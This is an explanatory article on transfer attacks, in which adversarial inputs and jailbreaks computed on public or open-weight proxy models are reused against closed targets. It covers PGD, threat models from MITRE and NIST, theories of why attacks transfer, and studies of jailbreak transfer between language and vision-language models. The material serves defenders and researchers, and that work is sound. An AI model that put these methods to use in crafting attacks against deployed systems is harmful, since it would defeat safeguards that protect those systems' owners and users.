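# Defending against transfer attacks built on public proxy models

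## What an attack through a public proxy model is

A transfer attack through a public proxy model is a way to make a machine-learning system, called the target model, fail when the attacker cannot look inside it. The target's owner keeps its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, private. The attacker instead downloads a proxy model, which is a published model that does a similar job and that anyone can inspect in full. The attacker finds an input that makes the proxy fail and sends the same input to the target, which often fails too. Papers also call the proxy a surrogate, source or substitute model, and use "transferability" to mean how often an input that fools one model also fools another.

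An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, dates the modern method to 2013, when two groups independently used a model's own gradients to compute adversarial examples. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) credits Papernot and colleagues (2016) with first demonstrating the threat from examples made on one model that also fool another. Most of this research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one of a fixed set of labels. For language models, the altered input is usually a jailbreak, a prompt that makes the model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse.

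### One attack from start to finish

Suppose the target sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and the attacker wants it to classify a photograph of a dog as anything but a dog. Public classifiers for the same categories are free to download, and the attacker can use one as the proxy. These classifiers typically take a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the proxy receives the photograph as a list of 150,528 numbers.

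The attacker runs the picture through the proxy and computes the loss, a number that grows as the proxy's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows whether to raise or lower each of the picture's 150,528 pixel values to increase the loss. The attacker changes the values in those directions, keeps every change below a limit, and submits the finished picture to the target once. The target's owner can't detect the attack before then because the earlier steps don't involve the target.

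Sitawarin and colleagues write the attack as

x_adv = A(S, (x, y)), with ‖x_adv − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, S the public model, A the attack algorithm and x_adv the altered picture. The double bars measure the size of the change. With p = ∞ they give the largest change to any single colour value, and with p = 2 they give the straight-line distance between the two pictures' lists of colour values. The bound ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The attack succeeds if T(x_adv) ≠ y, where T is the target. T must not be one of the public models, and it does not appear in the formula for x_adv.

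In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine attacks across 181 models. They used typical budgets of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each value in an ImageNet picture could change by at most four steps. Without a budget, an attacker could paint over a dog in the picture, and the misclassification would show nothing about the model. Real attackers don't have to keep to a budget. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which the people evading it cropped, masked or blurred their images without optimising anything.

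The best-known choice for A is projected gradient descent, or PGD, from Madry and colleagues (2018). It repeats one step:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(S(x(t)), y)) ]

L is the loss, ∇ₓ is its gradient with respect to the picture, and α is a small step size. The projection Π keeps each colour value within ε of the original. Many algorithms designed for transfer extend this loop, for instance by adding momentum or randomly transforming the picture between steps, so that the result works on models other than the one used to produce it.

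Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a target classifies correctly, and adversarial accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that it still classifies correctly. Sitawarin and colleagues assembled 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms for each dataset and let the attacker pick the most damaging pair. An undefended ImageNet classifier had 80.4% clean accuracy and 0.0% adversarial accuracy, and an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier had 96.3% and 0.0%. Other papers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. If the attacker will accept any wrong label and every input is counted, this rate is 100% minus the adversarial accuracy. Some papers exclude inputs that the target already misclassified, so their rates are not comparable with the others. Rates are also lower when the attacker needs one particular wrong label, which is harder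 to achieve.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels attached. In the version of Madry and colleagues, the defender looks for parameters θ that minimise the average over the training data of

max L(T_θ(x + δ), y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

In practice PGD runs against the half-trained model at every step, and the model then trains on whatever PGD found. The procedure is slow and it costs clean accuracy. The best ImageNet model of this type in the comparison by Sitawarin and colleagues reached 36.2% under the strongest transfer attack, but only 63.0% on unaltered pictures. (PubDef, their own defence, trains on attacks made from public models instead.)

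Gradient masking means making a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the model's errors. It is little help against a transfer attack, because the attacker takes the gradients from the proxy. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that broke 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, and they urge that every new defence be tested against such attacks before anyone relies on it.

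### Three levels of access

Researchers sort attacks by what the attacker can get from the target. A white-box attack uses the target's own parameters and gradients. Few outsiders have these, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst possible adversary. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends many inputs to the target and uses the labels or confidence scores it returns to refine the next input. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A transfer attack needs neither the target's parameters nor its outputs, because the attacker does all the computation on the proxy.

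Researchers use "black-box" in different ways. Fenaux and colleagues reserve it for query-based attacks. Vassilev and colleagues apply it to any attacker with little or no knowledge of the system, and they count transfer attacks as black-box. They use "gray-box" for anything between this and full knowledge, such as an attacker who knows the target's architecture (the layout of its layers) but not its parameters.

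Fenaux and colleagues consider transfer attacks the most realistic and threatening of the three levels. They argue that model owners guard parameters closely and can limit how fast anyone sends queries, whereas a transfer attack may need only one submission.

### Where the proxy comes from

The formula above applies however the attacker obtained S, but the method matters a good deal to a defender. The US non-profit MITRE classifies these methods most clearly in *ATLAS* (2026), its catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. The entry for building or obtaining a proxy, *Create Proxy AI Model* (AML.T0005), has three sub-entries.

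In an attack through a public proxy model, which MITRE calls *Use Pre-Trained Model*, the attacker uses an off-the-shelf model as it is. People often confuse this with two other MITRE techniques. In *Train Proxy via Replication*, the attacker queries the target repeatedly, records its answers, and trains a separate model to reproduce them. This proxy may imitate the target's particular mistakes, which no public model was built to do, but making it takes heavy query traffic that the owner can see and limit. In *Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts*, the attacker trains a model on data or designs representative of the target's or, in the extreme case, trains one from scratch on the target's own dataset. This method requires no contact with the target, but it does require the data, computing power and some skill.

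A defender can download every public model and prepare for attacks from each one, but cannot do this for models that attackers train in private. This is the practical reason for treating the two kinds of attack separately.

MITRE lists the attack in a separate entry, *Black-Box Transfer* (AML.T0043.002), in which the adversary optimises on one or more proxy models and relies on the result generalising to the target. The entry mentions proxies that the adversary has trained, but it refers to the general entry on proxies, which includes off-the-shelf models, so attacks through public proxies belong under it too.

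The current NIST taxonomy, published in March 2025, has no entry for proxies. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, whereas MITRE sorts them by the steps of an operation. Evasion without inside knowledge of the target has an identifier (NISTAML.025), but transferability has only its own section, in which the attacker typically trains a substitute model. Copying a model through its answers is classified separately, as a privacy breach called model extraction (NISTAML.031), although Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often only a step towards another attack. They discuss the public-proxy case most plainly in the part on language models, where they observe that transfer makes downloadable models a feasible way to attack closed ones.

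### The "transfer attack with public models" threat model

A threat model states what an attacker can know and do. Sitawarin and colleagues proposed one for exactly this attack and named it TAPM, for "transfer attack with public models". It has three assumptions:

1. The attacker has white-box access to every public model trained for the same task and can use any of them as the proxy.
2. The attacker cannot train or fine-tune a neural network.
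3. The attacker can submit one or more altered inputs to the target but cannot run a query-based attack.

Sitawarin and colleagues argue for limiting queries because some systems expose an attacker at the first failure, as when a face fails to unlock an account or a scanner catches a malicious file. In other systems, the owner can watch for suspicious runs of queries. The researchers' conference slides set a stricter limit of one query. They justify the ban on training by arguing that suitable training data may not be public, or that training may cost more than the attack would earn.

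That last argument is the weakest part of the model. Fenaux and colleagues assume roughly the opposite, that most targets are trained on data from public sources and that attackers can use it. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on which both teams ran their tests, are public. So the ban describes an attacker with a small budget or a target trained on private data, not attackers in general.

The TAPM attacker is strong in one respect. When Sitawarin and colleagues measure a defence, they assume the attacker knows the defender's strategy and picks the best available pair of model and attack algorithm.

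### Cases near the edge of the definition

Many companies take a public model and fine-tune it, meaning that they continue its training on their own data. MITRE notes that organisations often run open-source architectures in this way. An attack through the parent model meets the definition of a public-proxy attack if parent and target do the same task, because the parent is public and the target, whose parameters have changed, is not. If the owner has turned a general image model into, say, a detector of forged documents, the tasks differ and the definition strictly excludes the parent, though any sensible attacker would still start there.

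If a target model was fine-tuned from a public model, it seems best to count attacks built on that public parent as public-proxy attacks and to treat them as unusually dangerous. Fine-tuning can leave much of a network nearly unchanged, so the two models may share most of their representations (the vectors of internal activations that encode an input). An attacker who knows the parent is therefore close to a white-box position. A success rate averaged over many unrelated public models will probably understate this risk.

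If an owner deploys a public model unchanged, none of its parameters are secret, and an attack through a downloaded copy is a white-box attack.

LGV, one of the nine attacks that Fenaux and colleagues ran, retrains the public model for a while before using it. TAPM does not allow this, even if the retraining takes little compute. An attacker who combines several public models needs no extra access, and MITRE's entry on transfer allows it, but the formula of Sitawarin and colleagues covers only one public model S at a time.

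Repeated submission is harder to classify. Suppose the attacker prepares one version of the dog picture for each of the 264 pairs of model and algorithm and sends them in turn until one works. The target's answers don't shape any of the pictures, so each is a pure transfer attack, and "one or more" inputs sets no maximum. But the attacker uses those answers to choose among the pictures. Sitawarin and colleagues report accuracy against the single worst pair. An attacker who can try a different pair for each picture would do at least as well, and possibly better.

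### Language models

With a language model, the altered input is text, which is discrete, so an attacker can't change a word by a small amount such as 4/255. Looser conditions therefore replace the norm and the budget ε, such as requiring any added text to look statistically like ordinary prose. The proxy is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the parameters.

There is no correct label y either. The attacker wants the model to comply with a request it should refuse, and a judge J, either a person or another model, has to read the reply and decide whether it complies. The attack succeeds if J(x, T(x_adv)) = 1, where x is the forbidden request and x_adv is the attack prompt used to make it. The attack success rate depends on both the judge and the target. A judge that counts every reply without a refusal as a success will report more successes than one that also checks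 whether the reply is useful, so rates from different judges are not comparable. The counterpart of clean accuracy is how well the model handles ordinary requests, including harmless ones it should not refuse.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish universal attack prompts, which work across many different requests, from transferable ones, which work on models other than the one used to create them. The worry for closed systems is text with both properties, since an attacker could compute it once on an open-weight model and reuse it.

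Sitawarin and colleagues tested TAPM only on image classifiers, and it fits language models unevenly. General-purpose chat models all do much the same task, so proxies are plentiful. But TAPM's limit on queries fits badly, because a chat service expects a long stream of messages from every user, and one refused prompt does not expose an attacker as a failed face scan might. Some automated query-based attacks exploit this by repeatedly having one model write prompts, the target answer them and a third model judge the answers. Vassilev and colleagues add that the resulting prompts may also work on other closed models. The first target would then have served as a proxy, but TAPM does not cover proxies whose parameters the attacker never saw.

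## Why an input that fools one model often fools another

It isn't obvious why an adversarial example tuned to the proxy's parameters should also fool a target with different parameters, often a different architecture, and sometimes different training data. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* describes experiments in which examples transferred even between models built with different machine-learning methods, so a quirk of neural networks can't fully explain why this happens.

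Researchers who study image classifiers have proposed that attacks transfer because models' gradients partly agree, because models are vulnerable along the same directions, or because models learn the same fragile patterns from their data. These explanations are more compatible than they seem, since gradient agreement determines how much damage a perturbation built on one model does to another, while shared patterns would explain why the gradients agree. Language models and models that take both images and text are harder tests of these explanations.

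### Gradients that partly agree

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, work out what a perturbation made on the proxy does to the target. For a small change δ to a picture x, the target's loss is roughly linear:

L(T(x + δ), y) ≈ L(T(x), y) + δ · g

Here g is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the picture. An attacker who knew g would move the full distance ε along it and raise the loss by ε‖g‖. A transfer attacker has only the proxy's gradient, ĝ, and so moves along that instead, with δ = ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖. Substituting this into the first equation gives the increase in the target's loss:

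gain = ε (ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

The angle θ lies between the two gradients. The length of the proxy's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters.

If ε = 0.5, ‖g‖ = 2 and cos θ = 0.2, the transfer attack raises the target's loss by 0.5 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.2, whereas a white-box attack with the same budget raises it by 1.0.

Whether a loss increase of 0.2 is enough to fool the target depends on the target's starting loss. With only two classes and the usual loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the model errs once that probability falls below one half, or equivalently once the loss rises above 0.69. A picture that the target classifies correctly with 95% probability starts at a loss of 0.05. The white-box attack raises the loss to 1.05 and succeeds. The transfer attack raises it to 0.25, where the target still gives the correct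 label 78% probability. By the same formula, the white-box attacker would need a budget of only about 0.32 to cause an error, and the transfer attacker would need about 1.6, though the linear approximation gets rough at that distance.

Examples that the proxy misclassifies with high confidence are more likely to fool another model, so an attacker who relies on transfer doesn't stop at the smallest change that fools the proxy. Demontis and colleagues use the whole perturbation budget to make the proxy as confident as possible in the wrong label.

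A cosine of 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, is large in a space with many dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and has a typical (root-mean-square) size of 1/√d. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so chance alignment is about 0.018, roughly an eleventh of 0.2. With only chance alignment, the change in loss in the example would be about 0.018, and the loss would be as likely to fall as to rise.

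Most image research limits the change to each colour value separately, which alters the formula slightly. The attacker then shifts every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of the proxy's gradient. Each shift raises the target's loss where the two gradients have the same sign and lowers it where their signs differ. If all entries of g have the same size and the signs agree on 60% of the values, the attack gets 60 − 40 = 20% of the white-box gain. Across thousands of values, even a modest majority of matching signs is enough to raise the target's loss substantially.

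Two other quantities matter in the analysis by Demontis and colleagues. The first is ‖g‖, which depends only on the target. A target with large gradients is easier to damage through any proxy, and a target whose training penalised complexity tends to have smaller gradients. The second is how much retraining the proxy on a fresh sample of the same kind of data would change its loss at a given point. When that variation is large, the attack moves towards a loss maximum that exists only in that proxy. Simple models vary less, so they usually make better proxies than complex ones.

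To test this, the researchers trained models to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the proxies on a different 5,900, and repeated the experiment ten times. The models included linear classifiers, neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees), each in a simpler and a more complex version. For each type they could attack white-box, the simpler version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under that attack. Attacks transferred better when the proxy's gradients aligned more closely with the target's. Work on Android malware and face recognition also supported the analysis.

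These were small two-class problems, and the attacker trained each proxy on data from the same source as the target's. A downloaded model may align less well with the target. The formula also describes a single small step, whereas PGD takes many, and gradients that agree at the original picture may not agree further from it. Still, defenders can use the formula as a guide, and some ensemble defences train their members to have dissimilar gradients. The formula can't explain why two separately trained networks agree so much better than chance.

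### Vulnerable directions in common

A small change to a picture may fool a model along many directions, not just the gradient. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated that adversarial examples span a connected region of about 25 dimensions, which they call an adversarial subspace. They also found that two different models share a significant fraction of their adversarial subspaces. According to the survey, the directions they measured don't form a basis for all adversarial inputs, but the number of directions is a good indication of how large the space is.

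This overlap would not arise by chance, because two random 25-dimensional subspaces of a 3,072-dimensional space almost certainly have no direction in common. A direction picked at random would have, on average, only 25/3,072 (0.8%) of its squared length inside the target's subspace. Tramèr and colleagues also found that adversarial subspaces with more dimensions are more likely to intersect. A defender who blocks one direction of attack therefore leaves many others open.

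Tramèr and colleagues also compared decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of inputs where a model's answer changes from one label to another. Suppose you start at a picture of a dog and move in a straight line until the proxy's answer changes, then continue until the target's answer changes too. If the second point is close to the first, an example that goes a little too far for the proxy will also fool the target. They found that the boundaries of different models are close in arbitrary directions, including ones that have nothing to do with an attack. So transfer seems to be a by-product of the models dividing up the space of pictures in nearly the same way.

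Accurate models do not have to share adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues derived conditions on the data under which simple types of model must share them, but also gave examples in which transfer does not occur. Suppose every picture contains two complete clues to its label, one in the left half and one in the right. If one classifier learns to use only the left half and another only the right, both are perfectly accurate. Each classifier's gradient is zero everywhere in the half it ignores, so cos θ = 0 and an attack on one does nothing to the other.

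Two models can therefore both be accurate without making the same mistakes. Since real classifiers often do make the same mistakes, they must rely on the same features of the input.

### Fragile patterns that really do predict the label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features. These are patterns in the data that predict the correct label well but make no sense to people, and a small change to the input can reverse them. On this view, models learn these patterns because using them improves accuracy, so separately trained models are likely to learn the same ones. An attacker who reverses such a pattern can therefore fool all the models that learned it.

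A pattern can identify a class reliably and still be easy for an attacker to reverse. Suppose that in dog pictures, each of the 3,072 colour values is on average 2 steps higher (out of 255) along some fixed pattern of ups and downs, and in cat pictures 2 steps lower. Each value also varies randomly by about 25 steps, which hides the pattern from the eye. A classifier that adds up all the values along the pattern gets an average total of 3,072 × 2 = 6,144 for dogs. The random variation partly cancels in the sum, leaving a standard deviation of only about 25 × √3,072 ≈ 1,386. The average is therefore more than four standard deviations from zero, and if the variation in each value is independent, the classifier is right more than 99.99% of the time. If an attacker shifts each value in the dog pictures by 4 steps against the pattern, half of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8, the average total becomes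 −6,144 and the classifier mistakes more than 99.99% of the dogs for cats. The same shift also fools other models that rely on this pattern, whatever their architecture.

The account also explains why the gradients partly agree. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a shared part s, which comes from patterns both models use, and a private part, and that all these parts are perpendicular to one another. Then ĝ · g = ‖s‖², and if the two gradients are equally long, cos θ is the fraction of each gradient's squared length that comes from s. A cosine of 0.2 would mean a fifth of each gradient's squared length comes from shared patterns. In the picture with separate clues on the left and right, the shared part is zero.

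*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that Ilyas and colleagues showed non-robust features can account for much, if not all, of neural networks' high accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet, and that perturbing these features produces attacks that transfer. But it argues that non-robust features are not a separate kind of clue. They rest on the same underlying patterns as robust features, it argues, and so may be less alien than they look. As support, it uses this connection to build highly effective targeted attacks, which must make another model choose one particular wrong label.

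The disagreement matters for defence. If fragile features are separate from robust ones, a defender could in principle train a model to ignore the fragile ones and lose only the accuracy they supplied. If the two are entangled, removing the fragile features may also damage the robust ones. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs, which is compatible with either view.

Shared features seem to be the most basic of the three explanations for image classifiers, because the other two follow from them. But nobody can list the features a large network uses, so researchers have to infer that two models share features from how similarly they behave. This makes the theory hard to test on its own.

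### Language models with similar representations

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ask whether jailbreaks transfer between models that represent ordinary prompts in similar ways. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Another language model scored every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

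Most such experiments collect fewer than ten answers, but the results show why ten are useful. For nearly one prompt in five, the same model's answers ranged from the lowest possible score to the highest, so an experiment that records a single answer can miss a jailbreak that works or count one that usually fails. Angell and colleagues define a jailbreak's strength as its average score on the proxy and its success as its best score on the target.

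To compare two models, they ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each and took the representation of the final token (a word or part of a word) four-fifths of the way through the layers. For every prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the nearest representations. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour pairs found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. For example, if the models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Two unrelated lists would share about one neighbour in 100, for a similarity of 0.005.

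This measure can compare representations of different lengths, and rotating or uniformly rescaling all of a model's representations does not change the result. Using harmless prompts keeps the models' refusals out of the comparison.

The more similar two models' representations were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. No pair with high similarity had poor transfer, but some pairs with low similarity transferred well, so similar representations seem nearly sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

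Angell and colleagues score each pair of models by the chance that a prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the proxy than one that failed on the target. This measures how predictable transfer is, not how often it happens. A pair could score well even if only a few jailbreaks transferred, provided those few were the strongest on the proxy. Angell and colleagues also found a tighter relation among models with at least 14 billion parameters and suggest that the effect grows with scale. But only six of their 20 models are that large, and three of those are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters.

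Models with similar representations often come from the same developer, which may have used the same data and safety training for all of them. Attacks could transfer between these models because of that shared data or training, rather than because their representations are similar.

To separate the two, Angell and colleagues deliberately made models more alike. They used distillation, training a proxy to imitate the answers that a target from a different family gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. The target never received a harmful request. They also mixed in 5,120 refusals that the proxy had written before training, so that it would keep its safeguards.

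They did this for three pairs of models. Similarity rose most when Qwen 2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B, from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. The other pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the proxy worked better on the target after distillation. New attacks computed on the distilled proxies also transferred better than attacks computed on the original proxies.

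This is the best evidence that similarity causes transfer, but it leaves some doubt. Training a proxy on thousands of refusals may make it harder to jailbreak. Only more effective prompts would then count as strong, and those might work better against any target. Training a proxy in the same way on a third model's answers would show how much of the gain comes from imitating the target. Transfer also didn't follow the same curve as similarity, which jumped early in training and then levelled off. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. They also acknowledge that three pairs, each trained once with one set of settings, is a small sample.

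A distilled proxy is not an off-the-shelf model, and MITRE would classify it as replication of the target. The experiment is still a concern for defenders because the attacker needs only harmless answers to build the proxy. A filter that looks for malicious requests would find nothing, and the only visible sign would be the volume of 52,000 queries.

The published version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), adds that prompts asking the model to play a persona transfer far more often than prompts that hide the request in a cipher. Angell and colleagues take this as support for their account, because persona prompts use ordinary language that all the models represent in similar ways, while a cipher depends on one model's peculiarities. Model size may also contribute, since a model with 500 million parameters may be unable to decode a cipher that a much larger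 one decodes easily.

A more specific measure than overall similarity may also be possible. Arditi and colleagues had found that whether a model refuses depends largely on one direction in its representations, called the refusal direction. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) studied jailbreaks that add a suffix to a request. Requests whose representations were less aligned with the refusal direction were easier to jailbreak, and their jailbreaks transferred more. Suffixes that transferred tended to push the representation away from the refusal direction and also perpendicular to it. Similarity in meaning between requests predicted transfer only weakly. These findings fit the view that transfer depends on shared geometry, and they narrow down which part of the geometry matters.

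*One Leak Away* (2025) found that a public model's representations predicted, with around 75% accuracy or higher, which jailbreaks would work on an unseen fine-tuned version of that model.

### Image jailbreaks that failed to transfer

Vision-language models are harder to fool with transferred attacks than shared features and similar representations alone would predict. Attacks transfer between image classifiers and between language models, so one would expect them to transfer between systems made from both. A vision-language model takes pictures and text together and answers in text. Its vision encoder turns a picture into a list of vectors, a small network called the projector converts those vectors into ones that the language model can take as input, and the language model writes the answer.

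Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried this with more than 40 open vision-language models. They used gradients to optimise each picture until a model given that picture would comply with many different harmful requests. Another language model then scored the answers on whether they were both harmful and useful.

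Every picture worked on the model it was made for, usually after fewer than 500 steps of optimisation, but almost none worked on any other model. This was true whether or not the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model, and whether or not the language model had undergone safety training.

Next they optimised each picture against eight models at once, a standard way of improving transfer. All eight were fooled after about as many steps as one model needs, but the picture still failed on every model outside the group. The gradient formula suggests how this can happen. If the eight models have perpendicular gradients, an attacker can divide a perturbation of length ε equally among the eight directions. Each model then receives a component of length ε/√8, which has about 35% of the full effect, and a ninth model whose gradient is perpendicular to the other eight receives none.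 Attacking a group improves transfer only if the models share a weakness that the attack can find, and a picture has enough dimensions for the attack to find a separate solution for each of the eight models instead.

Transfer appeared only between nearly identical models. In one test, four models started from identical parameters and trained on overlapping data. A picture made for one of them raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, while the score on the model it was made for was about 87.5%. In another test, a picture optimised against a model after one pass through its training data lost its effect as training continued. After three passes, the model's score with the picture was about 40%, not far above its score of about 30% without an attack.

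Developers can train the projector and the language model together from the start, or train the projector alone first and then train both together. Surprisingly, an image made to fool a model trained the first way had no effect on its counterpart trained the second way, even though both started with identical parameters.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues attacked groups of these near-copies. With eight of them, the picture was almost as effective as possible on the remaining model, except when that model was the one with the two-stage training. They say that they do not claim transfer attacks on vision-language models are impossible, and that they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar". The experiments rule out an easy attack with unrelated public models using the method they tried, but provide little evidence about a target whose near relatives are public.

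### Why changing an input differs from changing a representation

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* offers an explanation for both the successes and the failure. Attacks that change the input in a form common to all models transfer readily. Attacks that change a model's internal representation transfer only if the two models' representations are aligned, meaning that the same direction has the same meaning in both.

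A pair of very simple networks is enough to show why. Let the first turn an input x into a representation h = Wx and then compute its output as a · h, where W is a table of parameters and a is a list of them. Build the second network by rotating everything inside the first. If Q is a rotation, the second network's representation is QWx, and it reads its output along Qa instead of a. Rotating two vectors together leaves their product unchanged, so

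(Qa) · (QWx) = a · (Wx)

for every x. The two networks are functionally identical, and no one could tell them apart from their answers.

The networks give the same output as each other for every input, including when an attacker changes x to x + δ. The attack therefore transfers perfectly, even though the networks' parameters differ throughout.

Now suppose the attacker adds a vector r to the first network's representation instead. The output changes by a · r, and for a given length ε the best choice is r = εa/‖a‖, which changes the output by ε‖a‖. The second network reads along Qa, so adding the same r to its representation changes its output by

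(Qa) · r = ε‖a‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between a and Qa. This has the same form as the formula of Demontis and colleagues, with internal activations in the place of colour values. The fraction of the effect that transfers is cos φ. For a random rotation, Qa points in a random direction, so the average of cos φ is zero and its average size, ignoring the sign, is about √(2/(πd)). A representation with d = 4,096 dimensions gives √(2/(3.1416 × 4,096)) ≈ 0.0125. On average about 1.2% of the effect transfers, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way.

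Text is a shared form of input because tokenizers split it into discrete units that different models treat in much the same way. Images are also inputs, so by the argument above, an image jailbreak should transfer perfectly between two functionally identical vision-language models. The explanation therefore needs a further, empirical claim. Each vision-language model has its own projector, and these projectors are not aligned with one another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* argues that the same altered image reaches different language models as perpendicular vectors, so an image attack amounts to an attack on the representation.

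The observations of Schaeffer and colleagues fit this explanation well. Sharing an encoder or a language model did not help attacks transfer, since neither aligns the projectors. Models that started with the same projector showed some transfer, which faded as training moved them apart. Transfer vanished when training began with the projector alone, plausibly because that stage moved it far from its starting point.

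*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* also reports direct tests of the theory. Attacks on the internal representations of ImageNet classifiers and of language models failed to transfer, although ordinary attacks on both kinds of model do. Text jailbreaks did transfer between vision-language models, so these models are not resistant to transfer in general. When the models' representations were aligned, image jailbreaks and attacks on the internal representations of language models did transfer. This last result is the strongest evidence of these, because the attacks began to transfer after a change to the one factor that the theory identifies as the cause.

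The proof covers much less than the experiments. It concerns linear networks that differ only by a rotation, whereas real models differ in what they compute as well as in how they encode it. The 1.2% figure is what to expect when two models are completely misaligned, and doesn't measure how misaligned any particular pair is. Models fine-tuned from the same parent will usually be far from completely misaligned.

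*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* suggests that mismatched interfaces between the parts of a system could act as a natural defence. AnchorRep, a defence for language models, is designed to move a model's representations away from those of public models. The natural defence has already proved incomplete for images. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report image jailbreaks that transfer strongly from a single proxy to other vision-language models.

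## Why keeping parameters secret does not protect the target

Companies protect a deployed model partly by keeping its parameters on their own servers, returning a label without confidence scores, limiting how fast each user can send inputs, and watching for suspicious traffic. Sitawarin and colleagues call such measures systems-level defences and consider them inadequate on their own. These defences hinder white-box and query-based attacks, but a transfer attacker needs neither the target's parameters nor its answers.

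The argument that this is a serious problem has four premises:

1. There is a public model similar enough to the target.
2. Inputs crafted on that model fool the target often enough to matter.
3. One submission can be enough, so rate limits and query monitoring find nothing unusual.
4. A failed attempt costs the attacker little.

If one of these is false for a system, its owner has much less to worry about. Most of the evidence is about how often the attacks succeed, because researchers can measure that on deployed systems.

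### Public models that are similar enough

Many public models are available for common tasks. Fenaux and colleagues gathered 190 image classifiers from public collections, including 81 ImageNet classifiers that come already trained with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

A commercial target may differ from all of the attacker's proxy models. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) list the main differences between laboratory targets and real ones. Outsiders don't know a commercial model's architecture or size. Its training data are larger and messier than academic datasets, its input images are larger than those in CIFAR-10, and it has far more labels. All of these differences should make transfer harder.

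The proxy only has to resemble part of the target. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) attack commercial vision-language models using four public versions of CLIP, a type of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021 to match pictures with captions. CLIP can't write answers, but it turns pictures and text into vectors, which is the part of the target the attacker needs to imitate.

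The best objection is that keeping parameters secret does seem to protect systems whose tasks and data are also private. For example, a bank might score payments using dozens of fields that only it records. No public model would accept those inputs, so the attacker would have to train a proxy on the bank's answers, which the bank could notice.

Unusual inputs alone don't protect a target from transfer attacks. Zhao and colleagues also altered chest images and aerial photographs, which have little in common with everyday pictures on the web. Their attack succeeded on 83% to 97% of the chest images and 73% to 97% of the aerial photographs, depending on whether the target was GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 or Gemini 2.5. These are general-purpose commercial models, so a hospital that sends its scans to such a model can't count on their rarity for protection. The result is weak evidence about a hospital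 that trains its own model on its own scans.

### Early attacks on commercial image services

In the first attacks on commercial services, described in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google without knowing the parameters or using the training data. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the altered inputs, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%.

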